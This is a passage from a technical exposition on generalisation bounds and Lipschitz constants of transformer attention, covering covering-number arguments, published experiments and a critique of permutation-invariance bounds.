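Both pairs of theorems predict that longer inputs will require few or no extra examples if the weights stay moderate. Tests of this prediction on small networks use functions that depend on only a few positions of a long input, because a transformer layer can represent these with moderate weights. Edelman and colleagues call this ability "sparse variable creation". They prove that one layer can compute any function of s out of T bits with weight norms exponential in s. If the function is symmetric in those s bits, norms polynomial in s are enough.

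In their main experiment, Edelman and colleagues trained a single transformer layer on inputs of T random bits, with the label 1 if three particular bits were all 1. The layer had to learn from examples which three bits mattered. As they increased T, the training set size needed to avoid overfitting grew in a way consistent with log T.

No learner could manage with fundamentally fewer examples. There are 161,700 ways to choose three bits out of 100 and about 166 million ways to choose three out of 1,000. Each label gives at most one bit of information, so identifying the right three takes at least 18 examples for T = 100 and at least 28 for T = 1,000. The experiment shows that ordinary training achieves the best possible growth rate on this task. The theorem alone does not guarantee this, because a bound on the gap does not imply that training will find a good function. The experiment does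 not test the size of the bound or its dependence on the norms, and it cannot test the factor C^L because it uses only one layer.

The same network also learned sparse parities, where the label is 1 if an odd number of the three bits are 1. This is a harder test of training because any one or two of the three bits give no information about the label, so there is no partial solution to improve on. Counting arguments apply equally to both tasks because the number of candidate triples is the same.

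Trauger and Tewari measured the generalisation gap directly. Each input was a sequence of zeros and ones, labelled with the majority value among nine fixed positions. They trained a single attention layer with two heads and an embedding dimension of 64 on 300 examples, and validated it on 10,000. They varied the sequence length from 20 to 200 in steps of 20, with five runs at each length and a new data set for each run. They trained for 200,000 epochs because the networks with longer inputs needed that many before they began to overfit.

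For each length, they reported the largest sum of absolute weights, the largest gap and the best accuracy among the five runs, taking the gap and the accuracy at each run's best epoch. The weights did not increase with sequence length, the gap showed no discernible trend, and the accuracy levelled off at longer lengths. The theorem assumes that the weights do not grow with the sequence length T. If they had, a bound without an explicit T could still have grown. However, the sum of absolute weights is only a rough proxy for what the theorem limits, which is the norm of the product of the query and key matrices, along with separate norms for the other matrices. One of these norms could grow without much effect on the sum.

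The simulation also cannot distinguish between the two theorems. At fixed norms, the factor √ln(dnT) in the bound of Edelman and colleagues rises by only about 9 per cent as T goes from 20 to 200 with d = 64 and n = 300. Five runs per length, without error bars, would probably not reveal an increase that small. The results are evidence against growth in proportion to √T, which would have more than tripled the gap over the same range.

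## How much attention can amplify a change in its input

The covering proofs used Lipschitz constants to limit how far a network's output moves when its weights change. A Lipschitz constant can also limit how far the output moves when the input changes and the weights stay fixed. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2025) points out that the two are connected. A change to an early layer's weights reaches the output through the later layers, so its effect depends on how sensitive those layers are to their input.

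Sensitivity to the input leads to generalisation bounds by a different route. Suppose every function in H has outputs between 0 and 1 and a Lipschitz constant of at most K, and suppose M balls of radius ε/K cover the set of inputs. Inside a ball, each function stays within ε of its value at the centre. Rounding that value to a grid with spacing 2ε adds an error of at most ε. A list of M rounded values therefore describes any function in H to within 2ε, and

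ln N(H, 2ε) ≤ M ln(1 + 1/(2ε)).

This approach uses a cover of the inputs instead of a cover of the functions, and the weights affect the bound only through K. However, M grows roughly like K raised to the dimension of the input, so in ten dimensions, doubling K multiplies M by about 1,000. Bounds based on partitions of the input space start from the same idea.

*From Small to Large* (2025), which bounds the generalisation gap of transformers on inputs of varying size, relies on input sensitivity in a similar way. If two tokens are a distance r apart and the scores have a local Lipschitz constant ℓ at that distance, replacing one token with the other changes each attention weight by a factor of at most exp(2ℓr). With ℓr = 0.1, no weight changes by more than about 22 per cent. The proof then tracks the resulting error from layer to layer. The argument works only if ℓ is finite, which for attention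 depends on the inputs allowed.

### The derivative of an attention head

The attention score from token i to token j is s_ij = x_jᵀWx_i, and P_ij is the resulting attention weight. If we ignore W_V for now, the output at token i is the weighted mean m_i = Σ_j P_ij x_j.

Now let every token x_j move by a small amount dx_j. The mean changes because the tokens move and because the weights change. The softmax Jacobian gives dP_ij = P_ij(ds_ij − Σ_k P_ik ds_ik), so the changing weights contribute Σ_j P_ij(x_j − m_i)ds_ij. Each score depends on two tokens, with ds_ij = x_jᵀW dx_i + dx_jᵀWx_i. Putting these together,

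dm_i = Σ_j P_ij dx_j + Cov_i W dx_i + Σ_j P_ij (x_j − m_i)(dx_jᵀWx_i),

where Cov_i = Σ_j P_ij (x_j − m_i)(x_j − m_i)ᵀ is the covariance matrix of the tokens under the attention weights of token i.

The first term is only an average of the movements. The second term comes from changes in what token i attends to, and it grows with the square of the spread of the tokens. The last term comes from changes in how much attention the other tokens receive, and it grows with the spread and the length of x_i.

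### Why dot-product attention has no finite constant

Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2021), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, prove that dot-product attention has no finite Lipschitz constant if its inputs are unbounded. They set x_i = 0. Token i's scores are then all zero, whatever the other tokens are, so each of its attention weights is 1/T. The derivative of the output at token i with respect to x_i reduces to I/T + Cov_i W, where Cov_i is the unweighted covariance of the tokens. Moving the other tokens further apart makes this covariance, and with it the derivative, arbitrarily large.

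With W = 1 and three one-dimensional tokens, 0, 100 and −100, the output at the first token is 0. Moving that token to 0.01 changes its scores for the other two to 1 and −1, and its output increases to about 57.5, which is 5,750 times the movement. The ratio is larger when the tokens are more widely separated.

The result holds for every p-norm and for multi-head attention. Adding bias terms to the queries and keys generally does not help, because some other token then has a query of zero.

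Attention's Lipschitz constant is finite on a bounded set of inputs. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) treats the restriction to bounded inputs as harmless in practice because the set of possible inputs is finite. Kim and colleagues are more cautious, because a finite constant may still be very large and because each layer receives inputs from a different set, which depends on the weights of the layers below.

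Normalisation layers partly answer this objection. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2024) note in *How Smooth Is Attention?* that these layers place every token on an ellipsoid that depends only on the normalisation parameters, so attention never receives arbitrarily long tokens. But normalisation can itself amplify changes, because dividing vectors by their lengths stretches small differences between short vectors without limit. Dividing by √(‖x‖² + 10⁻⁶) limits the stretch to a factor of 1,000.

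### Attention based on distance

Kim and colleagues also propose a replacement, L2 attention, which has a finite constant on all inputs of a given length. Its weights depend on the distance between a query and a key instead of their dot product:

P_ij ∝ exp(−‖W_Qᵀx_i − W_Kᵀx_j‖² / √(d/H)),

where H is the number of heads and W_Q must equal W_K. Each head also multiplies its output by the matrix W_QW_Qᵀ/√(d/H), which the proof needs.

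To see why this works, let z_j be the distance between tokens i and j after multiplication by W_Qᵀ and rescaling, so that P_ij is proportional to exp(−z_j²). The total variance under these weights is at most

Σ_j z_j² exp(−z_j²) / Σ_j exp(−z_j²).

Token i is at distance zero from itself, so the denominator is at least 1. A distant token adds almost nothing to the numerator, because exp(−z²) shrinks much faster than z² grows. The ratio is largest when all the other tokens are at the same moderate distance, and its maximum c satisfies c·exp(c + 1) = T − 1. The maximum is about 2.6 for 100 tokens, 4.4 for 1,000 and 10.5 for a million. In the example with tokens at 0, 100 and −100, the first token gives practically all its attention to itself, and the large derivative disappears.

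If W_Q and W_K differ, this protection fails, because a token need not be close to its own key. One can then place the tokens so that all the keys are equally far from one query while the tokens are widely spread. The weights are uniform again, and the derivative is unbounded.

With tied matrices, if one measures changes by their largest entry, the Lipschitz constant is at most a product of weight norms times (4c + 1/√(d/H)). For Euclidean distances, the factor is √T(4c + 1)/√(d/H). These bounds grow like log T and √T log T, respectively. Kim and colleagues searched numerically for the most sensitive inputs with d = H = 1 and T between 100 and 1,000. The largest derivatives they found stayed below the first bound but grew at nearly the same rate, so the logarithmic growth is probably correct, though the constant factor may be larger than necessary.

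Experiments with character-level language models on the Penn Treebank, a standard text corpus, measured how much performance is lost by making the constant finite. With a fixed learning rate, ordinary attention reached its best test loss, 1.017, at 8 layers, while L2 attention with tied matrices reached 1.008 at 12 layers. A third version, which divides each L2 attention block by its bound so that the block cannot stretch distances, reached 1.029 at 16 layers. At 2 layers, this version's loss was much higher than that of ordinary attention, 1.246 against 1.061. Ordinary attention failed to train beyond 10 layers at a fixed learning rate, but both L2 versions trained stably up to 18, and the extra depth made up for most of the third version's disadvantage.

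### Tokens in a ball

Castin and colleagues keep dot-product attention and restrict the tokens to a ball of radius R around zero. They study the local Lipschitz constant, the spectral norm of the Jacobian at a single input. Because the set of allowed inputs is convex, the Lipschitz constant over it is the supremum of the local constants.

Their bound follows from the derivative above. For tokens in the ball, the covariance matrix has spectral norm at most R², and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the last term in a similar way. Suppose the squared movements of all the tokens sum to 1. Adding up the squares over all T outputs, the first term contributes at most T, the second ‖W‖²R⁴ and the third ‖W‖²R⁴T. The local constant is therefore at most

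√3 ‖W_V‖ (‖W‖²R⁴(T + 1) + T)^(1/2),

which has the form C√T. (The published theorem for attention without a mask has 4T + 1 instead of T + 1, but the proof gives the smaller number.)

The factor √T depends on how one measures distance. If all T tokens attend to a single token, moving that token by a small amount moves all T outputs by the same amount, and the Euclidean length of the combined change is √T times as large. Measured by the largest movement of any one token, the derivative gives a limit of ‖W_V‖(1 + 2‖W‖R²), with no T in it. (With all norms at 1, this would lower the covering proof's depth factor from 5 per layer to 3.)

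Castin and colleagues show that the growth in √T is real by constructing inputs of the kind just described. When W has a negative eigenvalue, they put one token at Ru, where u is the corresponding unit eigenvector, and all the others at −Ru. The tokens at −Ru then give nearly all their attention to the one at Ru. With W_V equal to the identity, the local constant is at least

√(T − 1) / (1 + (T − 1) exp(−2R²γ)),

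where γ is the size of the eigenvalue. (A similar construction covers positive eigenvalues, with γ an eighth of the eigenvalue.) The denominator stays below 2 until T exceeds exp(2R²γ). In pretrained BERT and GPT-2 they find R²γ between about 100 and 1,000, so no real text comes anywhere near that length.

The upper and lower bounds both scale as √T, but their constants differ widely. Suppose W = −γI and R²γ = 100, with 100 tokens. The upper bound is about 1,740 and the lower bound about 10. Putting one token at zero and dividing the rest between two opposite points of the sphere, as in the proof of Kim and colleagues, gives about 100, so the true maximum lies between about 100 and 1,740.

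Such inputs are exceptional. Castin and colleagues fix a sequence of tokens and multiply all of them by a growing factor R. For almost every sequence, each token's attention concentrates on a single token as R grows. The variance of the attention distribution then shrinks exponentially fast, so it goes to zero even after the formula multiplies it by R². Only the average of the movements remains, and the local constant approaches a value of at most ‖W_V‖√T, which does not depend on R. A sequence containing a zero token is one of the exceptions, because multiplying zero by R does not change it.

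This limit helps explain where √T comes from, but it describes trained models less well, because their tokens usually attend to several others. It is also of little use for a fixed radius, where the constant can still be large at inputs close to an exceptional one.

A causal mask changes very little, because the same calculation works with shorter sums. The upper bound is the one above with T + 1, and the large-radius result also still holds. All later tokens can still attend to the first one, so a mask does not remove the √T.

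For extremely long sequences, Castin and colleagues also give a bound that holds for both kinds of attention and does not depend on T. It contains the factor exp(2‖W‖R²), which is about 10⁸⁷ when ‖W‖R² = 100, so the √T bound is better at any practical length.

### Measurements on BERT and GPT-2

Castin and colleagues computed local constants for individual attention layers of BERT and GPT-2 to see how real text compares with the worst case. Both models have 12 layers with 12 heads each and a width of 768. The researchers cut text from *Alice in Wonderland* and a collection of news articles into sequences, ten for each even length from 2 to 100 tokens. They then recorded the vectors entering a layer and estimated the largest singular value of the layer's Jacobian by power iteration, which avoids writing out a matrix with up to 76,800 rows.

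On real text, the local constant grew roughly like T^(1/4) in pretrained BERT, with and without a causal mask, and in a randomly initialised GPT-2. Over the range tested, this is a factor of about 2.7, compared with 7 for √T. On constructed inputs, the constant grew like √T. For BERT, the token vectors in these inputs were about as long as those from real text. For the random GPT-2, the vectors had to be much longer, with a radius of 100 instead of about 28, because growth was slower than √T at smaller radii.

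In pretrained GPT-2, by contrast, the local constant could grow faster than √T on real text. This does not contradict the theorem, which holds R fixed, because the average norm of the tokens entering GPT-2's attention changes with the length of the text. Castin and colleagues attribute this change to the model's learned positional encodings. The T^(1/4) rate therefore does not hold for all trained language models, and none of these measurements goes beyond 100 tokens.

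### Local bounds that use the attention weights

The bound for tokens in a ball ignores how attention is distributed, although the variance term vanishes when a token attends to only one other. Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, make use of this. At an input X, they bound the local constant of a head by

‖W_V‖ (‖P‖ + 2‖X‖²‖W‖ max_i ‖J_i‖),

where ‖X‖ is the spectral norm of the matrix of tokens and J_i is the softmax Jacobian for token i. If p₁ and p₂ are the two largest attention weights of a token, they show that ‖J_i‖ ≤ p₁(1 − p₁ + p₂). This is at most 1/2, when two tokens share all the attention equally. It is zero when one token gets everything and 1/T when all T tokens get the same share. On a large vision transformer, which treats patches of an image as tokens, the estimate exceeded the exact norm by only 3.5 per cent on average.

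For long sequences the new bound can be worse than √T, because ‖X‖² may grow in proportion to T. In practice the attention weights matter more, at least at moderate lengths. On 5,000 images of 196 tokens each, the new bound was tighter than the earlier ones across all heads and layers. Yudin and colleagues also derive a bound in √T with the factor 1 + 2R²‖W‖. This improves on the published theorem of Castin and colleagues, but when R²‖W‖ is large it does not improve on the version with T + 1.

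They then turned the estimate into a training penalty, which pushes attention either onto one token or towards an even spread across tokens. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, the penalty considerably reduced the local constant of the whole network. Accuracy under one standard adversarial attack rose from 13.1 to 18.9 per cent, while accuracy on unaltered images fell from 91.1 to 88.8 per cent. A milder version of the penalty raised accuracy under attack to 15.5 per cent and kept the accuracy on unaltered images. Reducing the local constant therefore made the network more robust, but did not improve its accuracy on new, unaltered images.

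To give a generalisation bound, the argument with balls needs a constant that holds throughout each ball, not only at the training inputs. One can extend a bound at a point to a small neighbourhood because the attention weights change continuously. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (2026) instead encloses each attention weight in an interval and uses convex optimisation to find certified limits on the output over a whole region. Methods of this kind certify one trained network near chosen inputs. A uniform bound would need such limits for every network in the class.

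### Why multiplying layer constants overstates the total

*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on networks with built-in Lipschitz limits, describes the product of the layer constants as an estimate that is easy to compute but typically far too pessimistic.

The product is exact only if the direction that one layer stretches most is also the one the next layer stretches most. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next does the opposite. Each has a constant of 2, so the product is 4, but together the layers leave the input unchanged, so their true constant is 1. With 24 layers alternating in this way, the product is about 17 million and the true constant is still 1.

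Attention is another reason the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants can be loose, because the product uses each layer's worst case. An attention layer's local constant is large only at certain inputs, such as a zero token among widely spread ones, and the layer below may never produce them. Skip connections can increase the product further. If a block has constant 1, then x + block(x) can have constant 2, and 24 of these again allow a factor of 17 million.

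Computing the exact constant is impractical because it is NP-hard even for fully connected networks. One alternative is to train the network so that the product stays small.

### Training with an enforced constant

Newhouse and colleagues trained transformers this way, with up to 145 million parameters. They replaced x + block(x) with a weighted average, (1 − 1/N)x + (1/N)block(x), where N is the number of skip connections. This average has constant 1 if the block does. They divided attention scores by the head width instead of its square root, removed the normalisation layers, and rescaled the activation function so that its slope never exceeds 1. After every training step, they capped the (rescaled) spectral norm of each weight matrix at a chosen limit. They mostly used Muon, an optimiser whose updates have a known maximum spectral norm, because it gave better accuracy for the same constant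 than the more common AdamW.

Newhouse and colleagues compute their certificate in two stages. They first bound how long the token vectors can become at each layer, because the attention constant depends on this length. They then combine the constants of the blocks, measuring changes by the largest movement of any one token vector. The table gives results for predicting the next token of internet text. LipsFormer is an earlier design with modified components. Newhouse and colleagues reimplemented it and computed its constant from the final weights.

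| Model | Limit on weight norms | Certified constant | Training tokens | Validation accuracy | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newhouse and colleagues | 1 | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% | 14 |
| Newhouse and colleagues | 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 0.7 billion | 36.5% | 292 |
| Newhouse and colleagues | 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 2.8 billion | 39.5% | 160 |
| LipsFormer | none | 10¹³⁰ | 0.7 billion | 30.1% | 61 |
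| Unconstrained baseline | none | none | 0.7 billion | 39.4% | 148,480 |

Matching the baseline thus took a constant of 10²⁶⁴ and four times as much training data. The certificates for the first and third rows are also slightly less strict than they look, because the method for limiting the norms in those runs was approximate and the norms exceeded their limits by around 10 per cent.

Most of the growth comes from the attention blocks, whose constants grow with the permitted length of the tokens, which itself increases from layer to layer. With a weight limit of 8, a feed-forward block has a constant of at most 8 × 8/1.1289 ≈ 57, where 1.1289 is the rescaling of the activation function. Averaged with the skip connection at N = 24, it multiplies the total by at most 3.3, so twelve such blocks contribute a factor of at most about 1.8 million. The attention blocks account for nearly all the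 remaining hundred orders of magnitude.

A constant of 10²⁶⁴ is clearly a very loose certificate and gives almost no information about what the network does. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, no activation exceeded 160, though other inputs might produce larger ones. Outputs of that size could differ by 10²⁶⁴ times the distance between their inputs only if the inputs were about 10⁻²⁶² apart, and the smallest positive 32-bit floating-point number is about 10⁻⁴⁵.

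Networks with small constants can still be accurate on easier tasks. A three-block transformer trained on the characters of Shakespeare's works reached 60 per cent accuracy with a constant below 2. Its validation loss was 1.29, compared with 1.47 for a larger published baseline, though Newhouse and colleagues caution that the baseline may not be well tuned. In another experiment, two small image classifiers without attention had certified constants of 15.2 and 7,618.8. Both were about 45 per cent accurate on ordinary new images, but the one with the smaller constant resisted adversarial changes better.

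The Lipschitz constant is also meaningful only relative to the scale of the output. Dividing all of a classifier's scores by K changes a constant of K to 1 but leaves every prediction the same. For a classifier, the relevant scale is the margin, which is the winning score minus the runner-up score. In the Euclidean case, Brau and colleagues guarantee that a prediction will not change if the input moves by less than the margin divided by √2·K.

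For text, the covering argument gains little even when the Lipschitz constant is only 10. At an accuracy of ε = 0.1, the balls then have a radius of 0.1/10 = 0.01. Newhouse and colleagues limit the root-mean-square size of a token vector to 1, and two random vectors of that size are about 1.4 apart. Unless training moves the vectors of two words very close together, no ball contains both, so the cover needs about as many balls as there are possible texts.

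## Counting inputs up to symmetry

A bound for a permutation-invariant network needs to count only orbits instead of all inputs. The reduction depends on how many distinct orderings each input has, which is often far fewer than the T! permutations in the group.

### Ten zeros and ones

There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sequences of ten zeros and ones. An unrestricted two-class classifier can give each of them either label, which allows 2¹⁰²⁴ labellings. A permutation-invariant classifier can use only the number of ones, from 0 to 10, so it has 11 orbits to label and 2¹¹ = 2,048 ways to do it. With n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the finite-class bound on the generalisation gap falls from

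√((709.8 + 3.0) / 2,000) ≈ 0.60 to √((7.6 + 3.0) / 2,000) ≈ 0.07.

This applies only to the gap between the loss on training data and the loss on new data. If the correct label depends on the order of the elements, an invariant classifier will still have a small gap, but both losses will be high.

The group contains 10! = 3,628,800 permutations, but the number of inputs falls only 93-fold because swapping equal elements leaves a binary sequence unchanged. A sequence with j ones has 10!/(j!(10 − j)!) distinct orderings. The number of orderings ranges from 1 for the sequence of ten zeros to 252 for sequences with five ones.

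Now let each of T elements take k possible values. There are kᵀ sequences, and C(k+T−1, T) orbits, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. (An orbit here is a multiset, a collection in which values may repeat but order does not matter.) The ratio of the two is

kᵀ / C(k+T−1, T) = T! / [(1 + 1/k)(1 + 2/k) ··· (1 + (T−1)/k)].

When k is much larger than T, the product in the denominator is about exp(T²/2k). The saving therefore comes close to T! only if k far exceeds T². The reason is the one behind the birthday problem: an orbit has T! members only if all T elements differ, and repeats are common until the number of possible values is well above the square of the number of elements. For T = 10:

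| Values per element, k | Sequences | Orbits | Saving | Share of 10! |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,024 | 11 | 93 | 0.003% |
| 10 | 10¹⁰ | 92,378 | 108,251 | 3% |
| 100 | 10²⁰ | 4.3 × 10¹³ | 2.3 million | 65% |
| 1,000 | 10³⁰ | 2.9 × 10²³ | 3.5 million | 96% |

The share of T! is a poor guide to how useful the symmetry is. The first row has the smallest reduction, but it is the only one with few enough orbits for a good bound with 1,000 examples. For a fixed k, the number of orbits grows only as a power of T, while the number of sequences grows exponentially. With 100 binary elements, there are 101 orbits instead of about 10³⁰ sequences, and the bound for 1,000 examples falls from about 2 × 10¹³ to 0.19. Unordered collections of 1,000 words from a vocabulary of 50,000 still number about 10²¹³⁶, even though symmetry reduces the count by a factor of more than 10²⁵⁰⁰, so no finite-class bound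 over all their labellings is useful.

### From a list of inputs to a continuous space

Real-valued inputs have infinitely many orbits, so one has to count cells instead of points. Sannai and colleagues do this for ReLU networks with a bounded Lipschitz constant, on inputs from the cube [0, 1]ᵀ, where each element is a single number. They count inputs because counts based on weights hardly reflect the symmetry.

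Takai, Sannai and Cordonnier (2020) faced a similar difficulty in *On the Number of Linear Functions Composing Deep Neural Network*. A ReLU network is linear on each of many regions, and the number of regions is a common measure of its complexity. For networks with one hidden layer of mT units, they show that the maximum number of regions grows like mᵀ with or without permutation invariance. For T = 10 and large m, the unrestricted maximum is at most about seven times the invariant one. To distinguish the two kinds of network, they had to count linear pieces as the same if a rotation, reflection or shift turns one into the other.

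The argument of Sannai and colleagues starts by treating each orbit as a single point. The result is the quotient space, in which the distance between two orbits is the smallest distance between any of their members. For the full permutation group, this space has a simple picture. Every input has exactly one sorted version, so the quotient is the sorted cube

Δ = {x : x₁ ≥ x₂ ≥ ··· ≥ x_T}.

For T = 2, Δ is half of a square, and for T = 3 it is a sixth of a cube. In general, T! reordered copies of Δ fill the cube and overlap only at their boundaries, so Δ has volume 1/T!.

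Next comes the cover. Cut the cube into cells of side ε, of which there are about ε⁻ᵀ. A cell that does not touch a boundary between copies has T! distinct reorderings, and a cover of Δ needs only one of them. That accounts for ε⁻ᵀ/T! cells. The cells on the boundaries, where two elements are nearly equal, add at most a constant times ε⁻⁽ᵀ⁻¹⁾, which is a smaller order as ε shrinks. For a smaller group G of permutations, T!/|G| copies of the sorted cube are enough to cover the quotient, and the estimate becomes

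N(Δ_G, ε) ≤ C / (|G| εᵀ).

An invariant function on the cube corresponds to exactly one function on the quotient, with the same Lipschitz constant. This correspondence carries over to ReLU networks because they can sort their inputs. For two numbers, max(a, b) = max(a − b, 0) + b, and repeated maxima and minima sort longer lists. Adding sorting layers before a network defined only on sorted inputs therefore gives an invariant network on the whole cube.

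To count the functions, we describe each one by its rounded values at the centres of the cells, as we did with the balls in the previous section. Neighbouring centres are close together, so once one value is fixed, the next has only a few options. The logarithm of the number of functions is then roughly proportional to the number of cells, C/(|G|εᵀ). This step does not require the training algorithm to be stable, unlike earlier work by Sokolic and colleagues on invariant classifiers.

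Finally, Sannai and colleagues put this estimate into Dudley's integral. The bound they state is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every invariant network in the class satisfies

R(f) − R̂(f) ≤ √( C / (|G| n^(2/T)) ) + √( 2 ln(1/δ) / n ),

with a constant C that depends on neither n nor T. For the full permutation group, |G| = T!. The first term shrinks very slowly as n grows, because n^(2/T) is close to 1 when T is large. Sannai and colleagues argue that dividing by √T! more than makes up for this. The factor √T! is about 1,900 for ten elements and about 10⁷⁹ for a hundred.

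### Why the factor √|G| does not hold

In their appendix, Sannai and colleagues substitute the covering estimate into Dudley's integral without writing out the calculation. The calculation below, which is not in their paper, gives a different power of |G|.

Write the logarithm of the cover as A/(|G|εᵀ), where A absorbs the Lipschitz constant. Leaving out numerical factors, Dudley's bound for T > 2 is at most

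α + √(A/(|G|n)) · α^(1−T/2) / (T/2 − 1),

where α is the scale at which the counting stops. (Without such a cut-off, the integral would be infinite. *Non-Asymptotic Error Bounds for Bidirectional GANs*, a paper from 2021, introduces the cut-off for the same reason.) Setting the derivative to zero gives α = (A/(|G|n))^(1/T), and the whole expression becomes

(T/(T−2)) · (A/(|G|n))^(1/T).

The dependence on n matches the one Sannai and colleagues state, but |G| now has the exponent 1/T instead of 1/2, because |G| and n enter the expression only through their product. Doubling the size of the group therefore lowers the bound exactly as much as doubling the number of examples. In Sannai and colleagues' stated bound, with T = 10, doubling the group would have the same effect as multiplying the number of examples by 32.

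A simple way to get √|G| is to ignore the group and set α = n^(−1/T). The second term of the expression is then proportional to √(A/(|G|n^(2/T))), which is the published form. But the first term becomes n^(−1/T), which is larger and does not contain |G|. The published factor may have come from this choice of α, but that is a guess.

For permutations, the gain is (T!)^(1/T), which is close to T/e for large T. The gain is 4.5 for ten elements and 38 for a hundred, whereas √(T!) would give about 1,900 and 10⁷⁹.

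*Sample Complexity of Probability Divergences under Group Symmetry* (Chen, Rey-Bellet and colleagues, 2023) applies the same balancing to estimating the Wasserstein-1 distance between two distributions. This distance is the largest difference between their averages of any one function with a limited Lipschitz constant. For finite groups and T ≥ 3, the error is of order (|G|n)^(−1/T) if the region that represents the orbits is connected. In some kernel regression results, |G| also multiplies the number of examples.

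Their theorem does not cover the sorted cube directly, because it assumes that the copies of the region lie a positive distance apart, and reordered copies of Δ touch wherever two elements are equal. The boundary estimate of Sannai and colleagues covers this case when ε is small. The simulations of Chen and colleagues cannot be used to distinguish the two exponents either, because they use one- and two-dimensional data. In two dimensions |G|^(1/T) and √|G| are the same, and in the two-dimensional simulations the error fell by slightly more than a factor of √2 each time the assumed group doubled in size.

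### A counterexample with a hundred elements

The stated bound cannot be right if C is independent of T, as a finite example shows. Up to reordering, there are 176,851 (103 choose 100) sets of 100 numbers in which each number is 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. Any two of these sets differ by at least 1/3 in some element, however their elements are paired.

Suppose every set is equally likely, the correct output is always 0, the loss is the absolute error, and we draw 9,843 training examples. One function that fits them is the distance from the input to the nearest set in the training data, capped at 1/3. It is permutation-invariant and has a Lipschitz constant of 1, and a sufficiently large ReLU network can compute it exactly. Its training loss is zero, but its expected loss is at least 0.944 × 1/3 ≈ 0.31 because the training data contain at most 5.6 per cent of the sets.

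A uniform bound has to cover this function, so it must be at least 0.31. For δ = 0.05, the last term of the stated bound is about 0.025, and the first is about √C × 10⁻⁷⁹. For the bound to reach 0.31, C would have to be around 10¹⁵⁷, roughly a tenth of 100!, which cancels almost the entire benefit of the symmetry. Letting C depend on T can rescue the theorem, but then the factor √T! no longer measures how much the symmetry helps.

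Without invariance, the 2¹⁰⁰ corners of the cube, which are all at distance 1 from each other, give a gap of almost 1. Given the same example, invariance can therefore improve the worst case at this sample size by a factor of at most about 3.2.

This is much smaller than the factor of 38 from the corrected formula. They differ because the covering estimate is accurate only for small ε. With k = 1/ε intervals along each axis, the orbits of cells are again multisets, and there are exactly C(k+T−1, T) of them. As in the finite case, this is close to kᵀ/T! only if k is much larger than T². For T = 100, the cells would have to be much narrower than 1/10,000.

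Balancing Dudley's integral, on the other hand, puts the cut-off roughly where the number of cells equals the number of examples. With ten elements and about 1,000 examples, a cover of the whole cube can have two intervals per axis, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024, while a cover of the sorted cube can have five, because C(14, 10) = 1,001. The resolution is therefore 2.5 times finer. Getting close to the limiting factor of 4.5 takes far more data.

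### The figure for three-dimensional shapes

Sannai and colleagues illustrate their bound with ModelNet40, a dataset of three-dimensional shapes represented as sets of points. For n = 9,843 shapes and T = 100 points, they put the bound at about 10⁻¹⁵⁶, compared with about 10⁻² for an ordinary bound of 1/√n.

The number does not follow from their formula. The square root of 100! is about 9.7 × 10⁷⁸ and n^(1/T) is about 1.1, so the first term is about 10⁻⁷⁹ if C = 1. A forgotten square root would explain most of the difference. The difference does not matter in practice, because the total is at least as large as the sampling term √(2 ln(1/δ)/n), which is about 0.025 in both cases.

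The comparison with 1/√n is also uneven, because that rate applies to classes of limited capacity, such as a finite class. For the class of all functions with a given Lipschitz constant on a 100-dimensional cube, the corresponding term without symmetry is n^(−1/100) ≈ 0.91.

The gain is reduced further when each element consists of D numbers, such as the three coordinates of a point in space. Sorting the elements by their first coordinate still gives a region of volume 1/T!, but the cube now has TD dimensions, so the gain is (T!)^(1/(TD)), or about the D-th root of T/e. In three dimensions, it is at most about 3.4 for 100 points and about 7 for 1,000 points.

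In the first version of the work, *Improved Generalization Bound of Permutation Invariant Deep Neural Networks*, Sannai and Imaizumi (2019) included all the coordinates and used a cover at a single scale ε instead of Dudley's integral. Their main term is √(2c/(T! n ε^(TD))) for a constant c, and they point out that √T! exceeds 10¹⁰⁰⁰ for clouds of 1,000 points.

At a fixed ε small enough for the covering estimate, the √(T!) improvement is real. But ε also determines the probability that the bound fails, and ε^(TD) is tiny in high dimensions. With ten one-dimensional elements, ε = 0.05 and c = 1, the main term drops below 1 only at about 5.6 million examples. The covering argument normally adds 2Kε for the error of replacing a function by its representative, but this bound omits that term. Adding it and choosing the best ε changes the exponent of T!·n to 1/(TD + 2), and most of the advantage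 disappears again.

### Equivariant networks and the stabiliser

Permuting the inputs of an equivariant network permutes its T outputs in the same way, so its symmetry does not make all the inputs in an orbit indistinguishable. Sannai and colleagues handle this case by considering a single output.

The first output, f₁, must be invariant to reordering the other T − 1 elements. The permutations that leave element 1 in place form the stabiliser of position 1, which has (T − 1)! members. This function also determines the other outputs, because output j is f₁ applied to the input with element j moved into first place. The Deep Sets layer has this structure, since each output depends only on its own element and the sum of all elements.

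A cover of the possible functions f₁ therefore gives an equally large cover of all equivariant networks. Sannai and colleagues obtain their earlier bound with the size of the stabiliser in place of |G|. This requires a group that can move any position to any other. If the group cannot, the positions fall into several orbits, each with its own function, and the sizes of the covers for these functions multiply.

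The exponent needs the same correction as before. For permutations of ten elements, the gain is at most (9!)^(1/10) ≈ 3.6, compared with 4.5 for an invariant network. For cyclic shifts, the stabiliser contains only the identity, so this count gives no gain over an unrestricted function with one output. An unrestricted function with T outputs, however, needs T separate covers. Needing only one reduces the logarithm of the cover size by a factor of T, and the stabiliser reduces it by a further factor equal to its own size. The two factors multiply to |G|, because a group that can move any position to any other has T times as many members as the stabiliser of one position.

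A small telecommunications transformer shows both savings in a finite setting. In *AI/ML based Joint Source and Channel Coding for HARQ-ACK Payload*, Doshi, Sen and colleagues (2025) train it to encode the bits a phone sends to report whether data packets arrived correctly. The transformer has no positional encodings. It takes 11 bits, padded to 12 and split into four three-bit tokens, and turns them into 32 numbers. A phone could store the finished code as a table with 2¹¹ = 2,048 rows of 32 numbers.

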